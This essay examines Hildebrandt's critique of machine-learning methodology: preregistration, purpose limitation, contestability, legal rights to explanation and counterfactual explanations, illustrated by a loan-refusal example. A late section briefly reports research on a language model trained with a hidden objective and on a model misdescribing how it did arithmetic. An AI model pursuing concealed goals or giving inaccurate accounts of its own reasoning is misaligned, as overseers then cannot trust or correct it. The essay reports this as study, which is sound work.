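Hildebrandt relies on a 2017 article by Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts, who distinguish exploratory from confirmatory research. Exploratory researchers may try many tasks, models and measures if they report the whole sequence of choices and give results on several measures. This produces a hypothesis, and to confirm it they must publicly register their data processing, model, measures and predictions before they test. Hildebrandt applies this distinction to products, arguing that nobody should use exploratory findings in real life.

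In 2018, however, Hildebrandt asked companies to register the design they "used to develop the application". Under that wording, a company could try twenty measures, choose the best and then register the design. Outsiders could examine the design, but registration would prevent P-hacking only if the company also had to run a new test afterwards.

Her second remedy is purpose limitation, the data protection rule that ties personal data to a purpose specified beforehand. Hildebrandt finds support for it in medicine. In 1991 Johan van der Lei proposed a first law for his field, medical informatics: "Data shall be used only for the purpose for which they were collected". He added that data collected without a predefined purpose shouldn't be used at all. He was concerned with the validity of conclusions drawn from medical records, not with privacy.

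Hildebrandt separates the purpose of the controller, the organisation legally responsible for the data, from the task of the algorithm. A hospital's purpose might be to decide which pneumonia patients it can safely treat at home. The algorithm's task was to use records of patients whom doctors had already treated to estimate the risk of death. She finds this distinction useful because a hospital that has to write down its purpose gives others something to compare the task with. In this case, a doctor could have seen that the task didn't match the purpose.

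Van der Lei's law is too strict if taken literally. Language models have learned a great deal from text that people wrote for other purposes. European law generally treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. Hildebrandt concludes that data collected for another purpose are unfit for a proper research design, but a more defensible rule is that whoever reuses data must show that they suit the new purpose.

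Hildebrandt's third remedy, agonistic machine learning, is named after theories of democracy, such as Chantal Mouffe's, that treat continuing disagreement as healthy. It would require companies and governments that make decisions by machine learning to explore other ways of modelling the same person or event. The people affected could challenge who chose the task, measure and data, and how they chose them. Hildebrandt expects this to make systems better as well as fairer, because these people know things the developers don't.

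A rival pneumonia team might have predicted which patients would die or need intensive care, and asthmatic patients would then have counted as high risk. Changing only the algorithm would have helped much less, since the rule-based program, logistic regression and Caruana and colleagues' model all learned that asthma lowers risk. Hildebrandt does not say how many rival models an organisation must build or who decides when they disagree.

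### Can a trial replace an explanation?

The strongest evidence against her claim about explanation comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

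Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Randomisation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so the researchers could attribute the difference in detection to the screening method without having to explain how the system recognises a tumour. Medicine has long used treatments without such explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

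Hildebrandt's stronger claim is therefore wrong, unless "sure" means absolutely certain, and an explanation couldn't provide that certainty either. The trial does meet her demand for "proper empirical validation". In her 2019 slides, she insists that research on data is not empirical research, and that nobody can weigh a system's benefits against its harm to people's rights without such validation. By that standard, an opaque system that passes a good trial is better supported than a readable one that nobody has tested.

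Explanations still do some things that trials can't. The researchers rejected the pneumonia networks while deciding what to take into a trial, which might have revealed the asthma error only after patients had died. An explanation can also help people judge whether a result will hold elsewhere. The Swedish trial tested one system together with radiologists in one country's screening programme. A hospital with different scanners or younger patients could better predict how the system would perform there if it knew which image features the system responds to.

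### Does preregistration help?

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part preregistration form for predictive models. Before training, researchers state their question, outcome, features, data, measures and the simpler methods they will compare the model with. After choosing a model and before evaluating it on the test data, they describe the model, report any changes to the plan and say whether they have already looked at the test data.

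Six doctoral students tried the form in 90-minute sessions. They had to predict depression among American teenagers from a 2016 school survey, which offered 12 possible outcome questions and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to particular variables or ways of transforming the data. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. The researchers asked what they would do if the test score was lower than expected, and three described steps that involved going back to the test data. Doing so without reporting it would make the final score misleading, because they would have adjusted the model to the data meant to check it.

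Six students from one university can't show how common this habit is, and the study had no comparison group. The study does show that people can fill in the form and still miss its point. Jessica Hullman, one of the researchers, writes in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that pre-registration is "still an honor system", since a researcher could look at the test data first and register afterwards.

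A team can also preregister a bad design. The pneumonia researchers could have registered their label, data and measure in advance, followed the plan exactly and still produced a model that treated asthma as protective. Hildebrandt can reply that she wants designs on record so that others can contest them, but that requires someone with the right knowledge to read the plan.

In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the experiment, and the journal promises to publish whatever the result. A lung specialist reviewing the plan could have asked at the start what treatment the patients had received. *Taming the Beast* recommends such reports for applied machine learning, partly to limit how freely researchers can adjust their analyses. In *The Potential of Registered Reports for Machine Learning Modeling in Psychological Research*, Jankowsky recommends them for psychology, where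 researchers often validate their models incorrectly.

The AI researcher Odd Erik Gundersen checked the top twenty AI journals and found that none supported registered reports. He could find no good general argument against them, but he thinks they suit only experiments that test a hypothesis. Exploratory work has no hypothesis, and an extra round of review delays publication in a field where researchers hurry to publish new ideas. But NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers assessed papers before their authors ran the experiments.

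### Models with many tasks and frequent updates

Both procedures assume that researchers can name a task in advance. The developer of a general-purpose language model can't list everything people will ask it to do, and may change the model every few weeks. No one could usefully preregister a test of whether such a model is reliable in general.

An organisation that uses the model can be more specific. A hospital that wants it to summarise discharge letters could register which letters it will test the model on, which errors count as serious, who will judge them and how many it will tolerate. It could repeat the test after each update. This would put the duty on the hospital as well as the company that sells the model, whereas Hildebrandt's 2018 proposal covers only the seller.

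*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a paper on language technology research, describes a proposal to treat the preregistration of qualitative studies as a "living document" that researchers keep updating. Such updates suit a changing model, but if the hospital can revise its standards after a bad result, the plan no longer constrains it. The hospital would have to date and file each version before running the next test.

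Trials are harder to repeat. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and published its full results in 2026, by which time a supplier could have replaced the software several times. Regulators would have to decide which updates are small enough for the old evidence to still apply. A cheaper test on stored mammograms could help them decide, though it would bring back some of the uncertainty that the trial removed.

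### Falsifiable theories and language models

In a later chapter on large language models, Hildebrandt connects the right to contest a decision in court with falsifiability, Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory be open to refutation. People who challenge such a model now mostly ask how it produced its output. She argues that in the long run researchers should test the theory that ought to underpin the model against real-world patterns.

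The idea goes back to her 2018 chapter, which uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of inquiry. A scientist observes something puzzling, guesses an explanation (Peirce's "abduction"), deduces what else should be true, and checks whether it is. In machine learning, Hildebrandt says, developers guess mathematical functions instead, so nobody proposes an explanation of the world that the data describe. In the chapter on language models, she asks researchers to propose such an explanation by working back from the outputs to a theory that could turn out to be false. She made a similar case in a keynote on 15 October 2025. According to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Legal Contestability and Scientific Falsifiability in AI Decision-Making* (2025), she said scientific validity comes from testing theories against evidence, not from metrics such as accuracy.

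Suppose a court uses a language model to rank eviction cases by urgency. One theory is that the model responds to facts that matter, such as children in the home, and ignores how well the tenant writes. Researchers could rewrite 200 applications in clumsier English without changing the facts. If the model then ranks 60 of them as less urgent, the theory is false, and a tenant's lawyer can use that result without knowing how the model works internally.

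The developer might answer that it has no theory and claims only that the rankings agree with those of experienced judges. That claim is also falsifiable, so a system can be open to refutation without any account of why it works. A theory still helps researchers decide what to test next. For example, if clumsy writing lowers a ranking, they should check what happens to tenants who have dyslexia or write in a second language.

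Falsification also doesn't establish whether the model ranked a particular tenant's case correctly, which is the question the tenant brings to court. Whether the theory has survived every test or been refuted, the court would still have to look at the facts of the case.

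## Explanation, justification and explication

People turned down by a machine-learning system usually ask why. Hildebrandt thinks lawyers and computer scientists often give different answers without noticing the difference. Suppose a bank refuses Mara a loan. Its program estimated an 18% chance that she would fall 90 days behind on payments within two years, and the bank refuses anyone above 15%. Mara has moved house three times in the past two years, and each move added 2.5 percentage points to her estimate.

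Hildebrandt uses "explanation" in a narrow sense, to mean an account of the logic or causes that produced the score. Here, that is the arithmetic, which shows that Mara would have scored 10.5% without the moves.

A justification gives the legally valid reasons for the decision. The bank could say that it has to check whether borrowers can repay, that it has some discretion over whom it lends to, and that it did not discriminate unlawfully.

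An explication is an account of what an action or design choice means to the people involved. The bank's developers took frequent moves as a sign of an unsettled life. But Mara is a junior doctor whose training sends her to a new hospital every eight months, so her moves were part of having a steady job. The bank has misread what she did, although its arithmetic can be correct and the refusal may even be lawful.

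### Why an explanation cannot justify a decision

Hildebrandt imagines a judge who convicts her of murder and explains the verdict by citing a bad breakfast, a wife who has left and fatigue from listening to defendants. Even if this explanation is true, it gives no legal reason to convict. An appeal court would overturn the verdict unless the judge also had valid legal grounds. Similarly, a complete account of how the program computed Mara's score would not show that the bank was entitled to refuse her.

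Governments always need a justification, because they may act only within the powers the law gives them. Companies have more freedom, but Hildebrandt points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to do business only within the law. A bank therefore has to inform applicants, act reasonably and obey the bans on discrimination.

She uses this argument against a common defence of automated decisions, that people are also biased and don't know the real reasons for their decisions, so we shouldn't hold machines to a higher standard. Hildebrandt replies that the law limits judges to certain legal reasons, whatever their psychology, and that the same limits apply when a program produces the decision.

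Hildebrandt's reply is right about what makes a decision lawful, but supporters of automation are often asking whether people or programs make fewer mistakes. Even if loan officers and a program could both give valid reasons for every refusal, the bank would do better to use whichever turned away fewer people who would have repaid.

A valid reason for a decision can also hide an unlawful cause. A loan officer who rejects an applicant out of dislike for foreigners can write "insufficient income" on the form, and that reason may be true. Hildebrandt allows for this, since a defendant can have a biased judge replaced, and an explanation of a program can similarly provide evidence of bias. In her slides *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*, Hildebrandt (2022) says that the explanation European data protection law requires helps people contest a decision on the facts but does not justify it.

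### Understanding and explaining

The distinction between explanation and explication goes back to nineteenth-century Germany. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey held that natural scientists explain events by their causes (*Erklären*), while those who study people and their history must understand what actions mean (*Verstehen*). His opponents wanted a single scientific method for both. Hildebrandt calls this the *Methodenstreit* (dispute over methods), a name historians more often use for a quarrel among economists in the 1880s.

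Hildebrandt places the sociologist Max Weber on Dilthey's side, but Weber wanted to understand what an action meant in order to explain its course and effects. Her own view is close to his. She wants to keep explanations, and she uses the word "explication" to stress that understanding and explanation depend on each other.

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle described boys whose eyelids contract in the same way. One has a twitch, another is winking at a friend, and a third is imitating the wink to make fun of it. A thin description covers only the three contractions, whereas a thick description includes what each boy is doing. The American anthropologist Clifford Geertz adopted the idea in 1973. He argued that anthropologists should explicate a culture by interpreting what its members' actions mean, instead of looking for rules that would let an outsider pass for a native.

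Hildebrandt credits Geertz with coining the term "explicate", but the word is much older, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already used it to mean nearly the opposite. For Carnap, to explicate a vague everyday concept is to replace it with an exact one that is more useful to science, as temperature replaces "warm". The bank did this when it replaced "unable to repay" with "90 days behind within two years". Hildebrandt wants that replacement explicated in Geertz's sense, with an account of who made it, what they thought it meant and what they left out.

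### Explaining the proxies instead of the model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Computer scientists have mostly taken "the logic" to mean the model's calculations. In 2022 Hildebrandt proposed that organisations instead explain how they chose their proxies. Mara's bank would have to tell her who decided that house moves should count, whether they consulted anyone who knew about lending, and what evidence connects moving with missed payments.

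Hildebrandt also wants the people affected to help decide what their actions mean. In 2019 she argued that people are "incomputable". She meant that others can compute people's interactions in more than one way, not that people have a small inner core that no computer can reach. Three moves in two years could count as instability or as progress in a medical career, but the bank's program allowed only for instability.

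Hildebrandt also proposes using machine learning to find conduct that doesn't fit its patterns, and treating false positives and false negatives as reasons to find out what the people involved were doing.

### The emoji experiment

Her model for this is an experiment from Aalborg University in Copenhagen. In *The Thick Machine*, Munk, Olesen and Jacomy (2022) asked whether a program could help anthropologists find situations that need interpreting. From public Danish Facebook pages, they collected cases in which someone had both commented on a post and reacted to it with one of five emojis: love, haha, wow, sad or angry. They deleted cases at random until each reaction had 35,000, leaving 175,000 comments, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. They trained a neural network on 80% of the comments, using the words but not their order. For the remaining comments, it correctly predicted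 the commenter's reaction to the post 51% of the time.

The human players were researchers from the team's own lab, all trained ethnographers. They played on a home-made arcade machine that stood on the lab's conference table for five days. It showed them plain green text, so that they had little more context than the network. They got 52% of their 188 predictions right. With so few predictions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the network and the players performed roughly equally well.

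They also made some of the same mistakes. When the right answer was "sad", both chose "angry" 22% of the time. The players recognised 82% of the love reactions but guessed love too often, and were right only 37% of the times they chose it. This may be because love is much more common on Facebook than it was in the balanced dataset.

Munk and his colleagues then looked at five of the network's successes and five of its failures, chosen at random. It correctly predicted anger from someone who asked how much of a charity's money went on "fat salaries". It predicted sadness from someone commenting on the news that a driver had died, but the person had chosen "haha". The researchers thought this might be morbid humour. They concluded that the failures point to ambiguous situations, which an ethnographer can interpret. In *Friction by Machine*, Madsen, Munk and Søltoft (2023) later used the term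 "data friction" for encounters between people's beliefs and patterns in data that could prompt new ideas.

Hildebrandt likes the experiment because researchers calculate first, then ask what people meant when the calculation fails. But ten comments are too few to show that failures indicate ambiguity. The network might also fail because its method is crude, or because it lacks context that the writer's friends would have. Munk and colleagues acknowledge that better methods for detecting satire might have got some of these cases right.

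The network also failed on about 17,000 of the 35,000 test comments, far more than any ethnographer could interpret. To test the idea properly, researchers could ask people to rate how ambiguous each comment is without telling them which ones the network got wrong. They could also use a current language model, which would probably make fewer mistakes, and those mistakes might be a better guide to ambiguity.

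### Outliers in fraud detection

Hildebrandt applies the idea to fraud detection, where she suggests that officials should treat outliers as cases to look into, not as suspects. Suppose a tax office's program flags unusual returns, including one from a woman whose medical deductions have tripled. An office that regards her as a suspect might withhold her refund until she proves her innocence. On Hildebrandt's approach, an official would first ask why her deductions had risen, and might learn that she now pays for her father's care. If several others give the same explanation, the office can change what its program treats as normal.

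The approach matters most before the office knows the answer. In the Netherlands, tax officials used a risk-scoring program to help choose whom to check for childcare-benefit fraud. They wrongly accused thousands of parents, often because of small errors in their paperwork, and demanded large repayments. Asking parents about the errors first would have prevented much of the harm, though officials would still have had to check the answers, because a fraudster can also answer convincingly.

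This kind of inquiry takes time. *Culture in the Code* (2026), which applies thick description to AI more broadly, calls anthropological fieldwork an impractical alternative to current methods. A tax office couldn't investigate every outlier this way, but it could study 20 in depth.

Officials also can't find the fraud a program misses by studying outliers. Suppose audits find fraud in 80 of the 200 flagged returns, which makes the other 120 false positives. The office then audits 500 of the remaining 9,800 returns at random and finds fraud in five. It would estimate that the program missed about 98 cases, more than the 80 it caught. Hildebrandt wants officials to study false negatives too, which they can find only by checking people who look ordinary.

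### What European law now requires

In February 2025, the EU's highest court interpreted the phrase about meaningful information in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

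In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation". The right's main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. The company must describe, briefly and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Austrian court could, however, accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the court or regulator, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

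The judges agree with Hildebrandt that the information should help people contest a decision, and that mathematics alone won't. But their judgment requires an account of how the system used one person's data, and doesn't mention who chose the proxies or what alternatives they rejected. A court could perhaps read "principles" to include what a score is supposed to measure.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, when a decision significantly affects someone who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of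 the decision. The high-risk list includes credit scoring, so Mara could use this right if a loan officer made the final decision, but the list's entry on credit excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, which has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a bank could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover its program yet.

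Article 86 comes closer than the GDPR to requiring reasons for a decision, but it doesn't require an account of the proxies either. The technical documentation that the Act requires from developers is closest to Hildebrandt's proposal. It must set out their key design choices and assumptions and what the system optimises for. This duty is also postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring, and the documents are for regulators, not for people like Mara.

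### What would help the applicant?

An account of the design may not tell Mara why the bank refused her, because the bank could give the same document to every applicant, including those it accepted. This is a problem on Hildebrandt's own reading of the GDPR. In her 2022 slides, she describes Article 15 as a right to an explanation of an individual decision after it is made. She says Articles 13 and 14 cover general information given beforehand, and an account of the proxies would fit better there.

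Counterfactual explanations are more specific. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change in their data that would have produced a different result. If x is the real applicant, the program looks for an altered applicant x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's estimate for the altered applicant, y is the estimate the applicant needs, and d measures how different the two applicants are. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching y. With two moves instead of three, Mara would have scored 15.5% and still been refused, but with one she would have scored 13% and got the loan.

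Hildebrandt was sympathetic to counterfactual explanations in 2019, but in 2022 she gave them as an example of work that looks only at how a system reached its output. This understates their value, because although Mara can't undo her moves, the counterfactual explanation tells her what to dispute. A description of the system's design might have buried the moves among 50 other features.

Her criticism still partly holds, because a counterfactual doesn't show why the bank counted the moves at all. The developers' choices also affect which counterfactual the program reports. Suppose an extra €400 a month in income would also have brought Mara down to 15%. The program would report either the income or the moves, depending on how its developers compared euros with house moves when they defined d. A counterfactual that identifies the moves, together with an account of why the bank thought they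 mattered, would serve Mara best.

### Looking inside the model

A record of design choices can also miss proxies that nobody chose. A neural network might combine postcodes and shopping habits into a close proxy for ethnic origin. Hildebrandt is right that people chose the data and the goal, but they may not know that the network has formed this proxy. Detecting it may require interpretability research, which studies what the internal parts of a model do.

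This research has become more useful since Hildebrandt made her proposal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The successful teams studied the training data too, so the result also supports Hildebrandt's interest in how people build a system.

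*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the network approximated the answer while another calculated its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

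*Machine Psychology* (2023) uses Geertz's term "thin descriptions" for accounts of a model's internal representations. It recommends studying patterns in how a model responds, much as psychologists study people. Neither examining the network's representations nor studying its responses would tell the bank why Mara moved house. But if the network had combined her moves with other data in a way nobody intended, interpretability researchers might discover this, and she could then object to how the bank had interpreted that combination.

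### Explanation as communication

The sociologist Elena Esposito, writing in the same journal issue as Hildebrandt, also thinks that people can get a useful explanation without seeing inside a model. In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) relies on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that communication never gives us access to another person's thoughts. When people explain themselves, they reformulate what they did so that the listener can make sense of it. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the matter further.

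Esposito thinks it is a double standard to demand that a machine disclose its inner workings, since nobody asks people to disclose the workings of their neurons. A program can remain opaque and still produce explanations afterwards, suited to whoever is asking. These explanations may even use information that wasn't used to produce the result. She accepts that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use the result well.

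Esposito's approach suits applicants who need an answer they can follow, and it does not force developers to use a less accurate model for the sake of transparency. But an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. Dun & Bradstreet's customer could understand the claim that the company had given her data equal weighting, and could have objected to it, but equal weighting did not explain the refusal. The court's words "actually applied" rule out such an answer, whereas Esposito's test of success does not.

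The language model's story about carrying the one did little harm, because anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95. Mara can't check her score this way. If the bank's program wrongly gave low income as the reason for her score, she would collect payslips when she should be asking her hospital for a letter about her training.
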